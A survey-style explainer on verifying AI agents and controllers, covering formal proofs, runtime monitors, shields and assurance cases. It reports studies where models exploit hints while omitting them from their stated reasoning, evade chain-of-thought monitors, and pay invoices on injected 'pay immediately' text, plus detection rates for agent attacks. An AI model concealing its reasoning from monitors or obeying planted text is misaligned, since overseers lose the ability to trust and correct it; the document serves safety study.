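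*VeriGate* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When a process reward model supplied the whole reward, its scores rose quickly but the share of correct answers hardly changed. One highly rated solution was set out in neat steps but contained a basic error. The paper proposes rewarding correct final answers and using the process reward model only when the final answers provide no signal to learn from.

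### Translating steps into logic

A language model can also translate an argument into formal logic for a *solver*, a program that searches for contradictions, to check. The solver tests whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion follows.

For example, suppose a company allows its agent to pay an invoice over €5,000 only if the director has approved it. The agent reasons that it may pay a €6,000 invoice because the manager has approved it. If the translation has separate symbols for the director's and the manager's approval, the solver finds that the conclusion does not follow. If it has a single symbol, "approved", and a rule that approved invoices may be paid, the solver certifies the argument.

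In *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call the second outcome a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate because people are less likely to question it. As with Lean, the check applies to the formula, not the sentence, but here every argument needs a new translation, which may be faulty.

The translation can still be worthwhile. Kekatos and colleagues' review describes Logic-LM, which sends the solver's error messages back to the language model so it can correct its formulas. Logic-LM improved accuracy on logic problems by 39.2 points over ordinary prompting and by 18.4 points over prompting for written reasoning. Error messages help with formulas that the solver cannot process, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no message.

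Results are best where statements have a narrow meaning. VeriFin, another system in the review, checks financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. By the rule of three, it probably accepts fewer than 0.5% of similar incorrect claims. This figure does not count correct claims that it rejected. By contrast, models mistranslated most of the descriptions in the planning benchmark mentioned earlier.

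A sound argument can also mislead. "The manager has approved every paid invoice from this supplier" is true if the company has never paid the supplier, but a reader will assume that it has.

### Does written reasoning explain the decision?

Even when every written step is valid, the model may have reached its answer in some other way and then written the steps to support it.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by changing a detail of the prompt that should be irrelevant. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

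Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to each question, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

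These models are now old, and current ones may have different rates. The tests also involve hints that a model can use without writing out its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), argue that models find it much harder to hide their reasoning when a task is too difficult to do without it. The running-sum experiment fits this view, because models without written reasoning soon failed. Written steps can therefore contribute to an answer and still leave out something that affected it.

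Checking an agent's stated reasoning can show that one decision is correct without showing how the agent will decide next time. Suppose an agent that handles invoices writes that it can pay one because the order matches, the amount is right and the manager has approved. If a program confirms all three claims in the company's records, the payment is proper, even if the agent actually paid because the invoice contained the line "pay immediately". But the valid argument is no evidence that the agent will handle the next invoice correctly, which may contain the same line and have no approval. To find out what the line does, engineers would have to remove it and see whether the agent still pays. Until then, they would have to check the records before every payment to be safe.

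## Can unsafe sequences be stopped while the system runs?

A program can do such checks before every payment. A *runtime monitor* checks a run against a specification as it happens, and many monitors can also block an action that would violate the specification.

Runtime monitoring avoids the problem of too many possible runs, because the monitor only has to check the decisions the agent actually makes. It also doesn't depend on how the agent makes them, so the agent can be a black box.

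A monitor checks only the runs it observes, so even if it has found no violation, the agent may still attempt one later. But engineers can combine monitoring with model checking. For example, the harness that blocks any payment without the manager's approval contains a monitor, and the earlier proof about that harness shows that this monitor works whatever the language model does.

### The invoice rule as a two-state monitor

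To enforce the invoice rule, a monitor only has to record whether the manager has approved the invoice, so it needs two states.

| Current state | Manager approves | Agent tries to pay | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Change to "approved" | Block the payment | No change |
| Approved | No change | Allow the payment | No change |

Suppose the agent reads the invoice, looks up the order, asks the manager, receives approval and pays. The monitor stays in "not approved" for the first three steps, changes state when the approval arrives, and allows the payment. If the agent instead tries to pay right after looking up the order, the monitor is still in "not approved" and blocks the payment.

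The monitor needs a separate state for each invoice, because otherwise approving one would let the agent pay another. Its memory use grows with the number of open invoices, but the work per step stays the same however long the run is. A third state, "paid", in which the monitor blocks further payments, would also stop the agent from paying an approved invoice twice.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

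In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to decide from the run so far, so it can stop a run only if nothing that happens later could make the run acceptable.

"The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" fails this test, and stopping the agent would only ensure that it never pays.

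Monitoring can fail for a different reason when a rule forbids leaking information. Suppose payment dates must not reveal which invoices are in dispute. The monitor cannot check this from a single run, because that depends on whether the agent would have chosen different dates if different invoices had been in dispute.

Some safety properties are also impossible to enforce. If the agent must pay within 30 days of approval, a violation occurs when the 30 days end without payment, and stopping the agent can't prevent that. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of its examples, nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this without controlling failures or time, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule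 that every request must be answered within three time units, because it can't stop the deadline from passing.

A monitor that can delay actions as well as block them can enforce more rules. For example, if every payment needs a receipt, the monitor can hold the payment until the agent has written the receipt and then release both.

Several monitors can run together because an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it. But blocking too much never violates a safety property, so even a monitor that blocks every action enforces the invoice rule perfectly. A monitor's safety record is therefore of little use unless we also know how much work the agent still completes.

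### Shields for learned policies

The invoice monitor can wait until the agent tries to pay because refusing to pay is always possible, but a car driving towards a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the car example to explain a monitor that plans ahead, called a *shield*.

Before the system runs, an algorithm calculates the states from which safety can still be kept:

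1. Start with all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose a car on a row of squares can drive at speed 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step, the driver keeps the speed or changes it by one, and the car then moves as many squares as the resulting speed. At speed 3, the car moves two squares even if the driver brakes, so the first round removes the states with zero or one square left before the edge. At speed 2, a braking car still moves one square, so the first round removes the state with no squares left.

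The second round also removes speed 3 with two squares left, because braking would take the car to the last square at speed 2, which is no longer on the list. The third round changes nothing. The car therefore needs at least three squares left at speed 3, one at speed 2 and none at lower speeds.

While the car drives, the shield allows only actions that lead to states on the list. At speed 2 with four squares left, the driver may brake or keep the same speed but may not accelerate. Accelerating would leave the car one square from the edge at speed 3, still on solid ground, but no later action could keep it from going over.

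If the environment can also act, a state stays on the list only if the controller can remain safe whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes this as a game between the two. The calculation resembles the one for the weakest assumption about a vision network, but it restricts the controller's actions instead of the network's estimates.

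A shield can give the learning agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or it can let the agent choose and replace only unsafe choices. Both designs protect the system during and after training, however badly the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrated this in several simulated learning tasks. Their shield does not need a full model of the surroundings, but its abstraction has to include everything the real surroundings might do. If the road is icier than the abstraction allows, the car may need more squares to stop than the shield calculated.

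On a slippery surface, an accident may be impossible to rule out. Newer shields therefore calculate the lowest achievable probability of an accident after each action and block actions whose risk is too high. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such shields in a small simulated world where the agent can slip into lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without a shield also learned the task reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

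Those shields need the model's probabilities, which engineers often don't know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of possible values for each probability and guarantees safety with high confidence if the true values lie within those sets. As the agent gathers data, the sets shrink and the shield can allow more actions. *ProSh* (2025) uses a second learned network, instead of a model, to estimate each action's risk. Its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

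### Handing control to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), needs less analysis than a shield. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, but a switch hands control to the simple one before the system reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't keep safe.

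Engineers first determine the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. A barrier certificate for the simple controller can provide this region. At every decision, the switch calculates which states the system could reach by the next decision, whatever the complex controller does. If any of those states lies outside the recoverable region, the simple controller takes over immediately.

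For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller could just brake fully. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the time between decisions, a the greatest acceleration, b the full braking power and m the required safety distance. The complex controller may continue as long as

d − (vT + aT²/2) − (v + aT)²/(2b) > m

The first bracket is the distance the car covers before the next decision if it accelerates at its maximum rate. The next term is its braking distance from the speed it would then have. With v = 20 m/s, T = 0.1 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 8 m/s² and m = 5 m, the simple controller takes over at about 32.8 metres.

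The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified, because the safety argument is based on its worst possible behaviour. But the switch depends on correct measurements and on the brakes being as strong as assumed. It can also interrupt the complex controller unnecessarily, because the worst case rarely happens. A good design returns control to the complex controller only when the car is well inside the recoverable region, so that the two controllers don't alternate at the boundary.

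For the invoice agent, the simple controller could put the invoice in a queue for a person. This is safe under the approval rule because not paying is always allowed, although it wouldn't help the company meet a payment deadline.

### Rules and predictions for language-model agents

Monitors for language-model agents usually check tool calls before the harness carries them out. In AgentSpec, a rule language by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, a developer writes each rule as a trigger event, conditions to check and a response. The invoice rule could trigger on the payment call, check whether the invoice lacks approval, and block the call if it does.

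The program by Xiao and colleagues turns their temporal-logic contracts into monitors like the one in the table above. If a call would break a contract, the program can block it, replace it with a safe alternative or refer it to a person. It also sends the agent an explanation, for example that the agent has to check the refund policy before issuing a refund, so that the agent can try again.

ProbGuard, another system by Wang and colleagues, tries to predict violations. It uses recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one situation to another, then calculates the probability that the current run will end in a violation.

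Suppose the invoice agent asks for approval. The manager answers properly 90% of the time, and in the other 10% the supplier sends a reminder first. After a reminder, the agent pays without approval 20% of the time. The risk of a violation is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% when the agent asks, but rises to 20% when the reminder arrives. A monitor with a 10% threshold would step in then, before the agent tries to pay.

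Four out of five of these warnings would be false alarms, because the agent would have waited for approval anyway. For the approval rule, it is better to block the payment call itself. Prediction is more useful for a robot or a car, because blocking the final action may be too late to prevent harm.

### How well do monitors recognise recorded attacks?

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through monitors that applied five general rules. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information to others.

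| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | None in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

On AgentDojo, the monitor flagged 52.4% of the successful attacks before the last harmful call, typically one call ahead. It flagged another 17.7% only at that call and missed the rest. On STAC, it flagged only 11.8% of all attacks before the last step and another 61.5% at that step. A warning at the last step is early enough for a program that can block the call, but not for a person who reads it an hour later.

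At the AgentDojo rates, if one run in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine. The researchers consider these general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

The recordings lacked information that the rules needed. The monitor programs were probably not at fault, because four of them flagged exactly the same 347 attacks on STAC. Users in AgentDojo send a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that requires approval before every transfer flags every transfer. By contrast, in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. A company that records approvals could expect fewer false alarms.

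More specific rules also help reduce false alarms. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule covering all transfers with one covering only transfers to payees who had not appeared in the account data. False alarms fell from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks.

Xiao and colleagues had better results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. In their replay, contracts cut the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. But they used the benchmark's reference solutions to determine which recipients were legitimate for each task. A real company would need another source for this information, such as a list of approved suppliers.

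This kind of monitor is rarely too slow to use. The contracts took 0.16 milliseconds per call, while a filter that uses a language model took about 500.

### Does the agent still finish its work?

Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. This widely cited result seems to show that blocking unsafe actions is almost useless, though *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which reported it, tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench.

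The agents had to help a simulated customer, for example by changing a booking, while following rules such as confirming the customer's identity first. In the version with a safety check, a *verifier* examined each action before it took effect and could send it back for revision. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, prompted with the rules, rather than a formal monitor.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
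|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were at least as low without the verifier, so it did not cause the low rates. These agents failed most tasks anyway and broke a rule in nearly all the tasks they completed, except for GLM-4-9B on retail tasks. The study therefore shows that this verifier did little to help weak agents work safely, but not that enforcement stops capable agents from finishing their work.

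The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the table, because we would expect more of the completed tasks to be safe if the verifier had stopped 94% of all violations. Most of the remaining violations involved made-up customer or order numbers. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining where a number came from, so the 94% may mostly reflect violations it could detect.

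Agents with verifiers and a separate planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. When the verifier rejected an action, the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, because it rests on one study that nobody has replicated.

Two other studies had much better results. Xiao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. The company's procedures allowed some requests but not others.

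| Protection | Allowed requests completed | Forbidden requests correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% |

Every row used the same model for the agent, so the large differences between rows came from the type of check. The language-model checker was about as safe as the contracts but blocked most of the legitimate work. With a weaker version of Gemini, the contracts still blocked 98% of forbidden requests, while the share blocked with procedures in the prompt fell to 45%. The contracts did not make the weaker model more capable, and it completed only 68% of allowed requests.

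These tasks suited the contracts because the benchmark provides its procedures in a form that a program can check. When the researchers replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from other agents, the contracts caught only about 75%, mainly because they did not cover every requirement. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software the system was developed from.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, measured how enforcing rules affected task completion in a simulated medical evacuation. A planning program had to send a casualty's record to a hospital as quickly as possible, but only some hospitals were permitted to receive it, and some transfers needed authorisation. Without a monitor, the planner always delivered the record but broke a rule in 77% of 400 runs. With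 a monitor enforcing the rules, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85% of runs.

In the 60 runs without a delivery, no permitted hospital was reachable, so refusing was correct. In 80.5% of the runs in which the monitor blocked something, the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record, usually with two extra tool calls. But this planner was a fixed program that the researchers wrote to respond sensibly to each kind of refusal. In a small test with a language model as the planner, the monitor again prevented every violation, but it also blocked an average of 4.6 calls per run when nobody was attacking the system.

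These results suggest that an agent can still do useful work under enforcement when a program can check the rules exactly and the agent can act on a refusal. Both conditions were largely missing in the study by Sah and colleagues.

### Irreversible actions and missing information

A monitor has to check actions that can't be undone, such as payments, before they run. In the evacuation study, the monitor tries each call on a simulated copy of the system and makes the real call only if the simulated result follows the rules. This requires a good simulation of the call's effects. A monitor that checks only what a tool returns can hide a bad result from the agent, but it can't reverse what the tool has already done.

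Stopping in the middle of a task can also do harm. Suppose the invoice agent cancels an old order to place a corrected one, and the monitor then blocks the new order because it is over the spending limit. Each decision follows the rules, but the company now has no order. A better design would check both steps before allowing the cancellation.

The monitor also has to receive every relevant action. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one. For the invoice agent, engineers should list all the tools that can move money and route each one through the monitor. The monitor also needs a record of who issued each approval, since an entry marked only "approved" does not show that the manager approved it.

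In about 29% of the STAC attacks, the harm lay in the meaning of a text, which rules about the order of tool calls cannot assess. For example, the monitor records the same call to the same recipient whether an email to a supplier is an ordinary message or contains a false promise.

Finally, a monitor must keep its record of past events when it restarts. If the invoice monitor loses its record of an approval, it blocks a proper payment until somebody approves the invoice again, which is inconvenient but safe. The loss is unsafe when the rule forbids sending messages after reading a confidential file, because a monitor with no record that the agent read the file will allow the message. Engineers should therefore save the monitor's state where the agent cannot access it, and have the monitor restart in its most restrictive state if the saved copy is lost.

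## What does a verified system leave unproved?

The company can still lose money even if the invoice agent has a proved harness, a monitor that keeps its record through restarts, and 3,000 clean test runs. The company's rule may not match its needs, the model behind the proof may leave out something that happens in the office, or the agent may change after the checks.

### Specifications that run but mean the wrong thing

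Engineers increasingly use language models to translate rules into formal languages. The 25% to 34% success rate cited earlier comes from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They asked models to translate written task descriptions into PDDL, a language used by planning programs. The tasks included stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

Of GPT-4o's translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks, 96.1% were valid and 94.4% described a task that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the right task. So in about 70% of cases, a planner could have produced a valid plan for the wrong task.

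The same task can have many correct descriptions, so the researchers could not just compare texts. To compare two descriptions, their program turns each into a graph of objects and facts, adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and checks whether the objects can be matched so that the graphs are identical.

The range runs from GPT-4o, which had no extra training for the task, to Gemma 2 27B, which had extra training and scored 34.2%, the best result in the study. Many errors occurred because the models declared types for their objects, as many PDDL files do, although two of the three kinds of task did not allow it.

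These figures are now out of date for the best models. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) report in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 79.7% of a sample of 300 Planetarium problems correctly at the first attempt. The highest possible score was 80.7%, because in 58 problems the written description contradicted the benchmark's reference answer. This defect affects half of the 6,172 floor-painting problems and may have lowered the 2024 scores too. Weaker models still do badly, with Qwen3-Coder 30B scoring 15.2%.

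Translating into other formal languages remains harder. On two sets of constraint problems, where a solver has to find values that satisfy a list of conditions, Sonnet's first translations led to the right answer in 40.4% and 61.6% of cases.

Since a wrong translation often runs without an error message, Vaccarino and colleagues had each model review its own work. On the planning problems, this repaired 159 wrong translations but broke 254 correct ones. They then replaced the review with fixed checks, such as whether the translation has as many objects as the text mentions, and accepted a change only if it reduced the number of problems the checks found. This repaired 104 translations and broke 12. Asking a model several times and comparing the answers would help little, because on one set of 500 logic problems, three attempts by Sonnet led to different answers on only seven.

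If the translation leaves out a condition, even the fixed checks usually miss the omission, because the rest of the translation still runs. Engineers can look for such gaps by applying the formula to runs that people have already judged. For example, if the invoice formula accepts a run with a double payment, a rule is missing.

### Models that leave out part of the world

A correct specification still has to be checked against a model of the system and its surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest a simple way to include doubts about that model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

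(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a probability ε = 0.001 of a mismatch between the model and reality, the probability of no mismatch is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The proof doesn't establish ε, so engineers have to estimate it by comparing the model with reality. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 independent steps without a mismatch to conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.001.

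A model that is accurate on average may still be dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. A traffic model could be right 99.9% of the time but wrong whenever a motorcycle brakes in the rain. A planner that uses this model to find the fastest safe route may then favour manoeuvres whose danger the model underestimates.

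Verification does not cover risks that the model leaves out. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this guarantee did not cover a short circuit or the physics of the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Even a perfect proof about the program would not reduce the other 80%.

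A monitor can detect some mismatches during operation. If the proof assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s² and the monitor measures 6, the car can reduce its speed and keep a longer distance. But the monitor has to measure weak braking before the car can adjust, and the first measurement may come in an emergency.

### What has to be checked again after a change?

Retraining the brake's camera network leaves the Lean proof about the controller intact, because that proof starts from the estimated distance. The measured accuracy of perception no longer applies. The same reasoning works for the invoice agent:

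| Change | Proof about the harness | Failure rate from 3,000 test invoices | Monitor for the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the language model | Still valid, because it allows any output | Measure again | Still works |
| The agent stores new memories | Still valid if the memories cannot alter approvals | Measure again at intervals | Still works |
| The agent gets a tool for correcting the order database | Prove again | Measure again | Check that the tool cannot create approvals |
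| Foreign suppliers start to send invoices | Still valid | Measure again for those invoices | Still works |
| The manager starts to approve requests unread | Still valid, but no longer prevents fraud | Measure again if the tests counted fraud | Still works, but no longer prevents fraud |

Evidence remains valid after a change if it does not depend on the part that changed. This is a reason to prefer proofs that assume little about the language model, even though they establish less. An update may also interact with an earlier one, so engineers should repeat some tests of the whole system even when each separate guarantee still seems to hold.

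An agent's memory has no version number, so it is not obvious when to retest the agent. A company could freeze the memory between tests, or limit how much the agent may store before the next test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's broader guidance on managing these devices over their lifetime is still a draft, while the European Union's device regulation requires monitoring after sale.

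Vehicle rules are similar. UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, requires carmakers to assess whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved, and to seek a new or extended approval if it does. The regulation covers software in general, so the same requirements apply to a retrained vision network as to any other update.

These rules require manufacturers to produce evidence after a change, but do not specify how to produce it for an agent. According to Mirto and colleagues, the engineering methods for doing so are still scattered across several fields.

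### Could proof be the basis for AI safety?

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of potentially dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would need a *world model* of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or put an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

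The main argument is that tests can't rule out what a determined adversary might find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The argument also includes a comparison between AI and bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers later understood the theory better and brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

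Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, describes a gatekeeper in a comment on a reply to critics. An untrusted AI system must submit a proof with every solution, and a simple program lets the solution take effect only if the proof is correct. The system can use any reasoning to find the solution, so nobody has to verify a large neural network. Lean was the program that checked the proofs in the Fermat project.

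In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a world model and a specification, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather have people analyse the threats directly.

Dickson uses DNA to illustrate the difficulty. He argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would have to measure the starting state of a whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, and then simulate it. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Misinformation is harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody removes its context, and nobody has precisely defined when that happens.

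Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that might really happen, as the abstractions used in model checking do. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the illness. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro's version avoids the biology by having a DNA synthesiser make only sequences from a list approved by a safety board. Engineers might prove that the machine follows the list, but the board would still have to decide what belongs on it.

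Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. Their model would include a range of possible human behaviours instead of predicting exactly what each person will do.

But a range can be too wide to prove anything. If a supplier's email might make the manager approve any invoice, the model has to include fraudulent approvals, and no proof about the harness can exclude them. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for this approach and does not recommend it for chatbots. She considers it better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and critical software.

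Hatfield-Dodds responds that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but use powerful general systems to show why they are needed. This is a fair criticism of the broader claims. Ammann's partial answer is to restrict what a powerful system can communicate. If the system must prove that its solution is correct and unique, it can only give that solution or refuse, so it has little room to hide a message. But few everyday tasks have a single correct answer that anyone can specify in advance.

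AI can now supply many of the proofs that the verifier needs, although Dickson, one of the critics, thought advances in AI were unlikely to help formal verification enough before it was too late. In his reply, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and the proofs described earlier show that they were right. AI can also help to write world models and specifications, but no proof checker can determine whether the models match the world or the specifications match what people want.

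In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) contrasts traditional systems, whose behaviour engineers specify by design and can check against evidence, with AI components, which learn their behaviour from data. Trust in an autonomous agent also depends on what Sifakis calls *cognitive properties*, which concern how the agent uses its knowledge to make decisions. A program can check whether an agent follows a behavioural rule such as "Never pay before approval", but passing a set of tests does not show that the agent takes the company's ethical standards into account when it decides. Sifakis notes that many official guidelines call for cognitive properties without providing methods to verify them.

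Testing would be too slow to verify even some behavioural requirements. Sifakis gives 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as a typical target for safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years for a single system.

### An assurance case for the emergency brake

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways combine different kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument from that evidence to a claim. ScenicProver automatically generates such a case for the brake.

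A simplified version could start from the claim that the car stays more than 5 metres behind the one ahead in at least 94.59% of drives. Suppose engineers have tested the brakes on a track and added a monitor for worn brakes.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is too small | Lean proof | The car's software may differ from the version in the proof |
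| The estimated distance is accurate in at least 95.59% of drives | Makers' guarantees and simulated drives | A real camera may make errors that the simulated one does not |
| Full braking is strong enough in at least 99% of drives | Track tests | Brakes wear out |
| The car warns its driver when braking gets weaker | Runtime monitor | The monitor may rely on a faulty speed sensor |

The first three claims support the main one through the union bound. The monitor helps keep the third claim true after the car leaves the track. No regulator would be satisfied with 94.59%, but the case shows that more than four fifths of the shortfall comes from perception, so that is where to look for improvement.

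The doubts in the last column matter as much as the evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reviewers record such doubts as *defeaters*. The engineers then have to refute each one, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, they could test the real camera on a thousand recorded drives. If it misjudges one type of lorry, they know which claim to revise.

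In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that very high levels of assurance require engineers to understand how each critical part works, and that this is infeasible for learned components. They call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Instead, they propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with several layers of simpler guards, the last of which engineers can verify by conventional means. If the guards can't correct an error, the system should at least fail safely, as a train does by stopping.

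For the brake, one layer takes the median of three sensor readings. Another could compare the radar reading with that median and slow the car if they disagree by several metres. A third could keep the car from driving fast in snow, where the laser and camera may both be wrong.

A guard often has to perceive the same road as the system it protects, and may use its own neural network to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend using guards that differ from one another and limiting each to narrow operating conditions.

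They also warn against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, because in many serious accidents every part met its requirements. An assurance case for Uber's test car would have needed a claim about whether the operator watched the road, and one for the invoice agent needs a claim about how many requests a manager can read properly in a day.

### How strong is the evidence on agents?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. They rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. Each of the seven is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

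The review used the Planetarium range of 24.8% to 34.2% to argue that specification is the field's bottleneck. Within months, Vaccarino and colleagues reported 79.7% for a newer model, so the range no longer describes the best models. The argument may still be right, given the results on constraint problems.

Dantas and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in six studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other six studies made no empirical claim to rate. One person originally selected the studies. Three of the authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed closely, which makes the selection more credible but does not improve the quality of the studies.

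Research on how long evidence remains valid is especially scarce. Mirto and colleagues' mapping study classified 105 of 262 papers as mainly about how agents behave, and only 14 as mainly about whether a system stays valid over time, for example as its memory or surroundings change. These counts don't measure the quality of the research. They also leave out papers first made public after March 2026, which could be many, since the field is growing fast and four fifths of the included papers date from 2025 or 2026. Still, a company that wants to know how often to retest an agent with a growing memory has very little research to go on.
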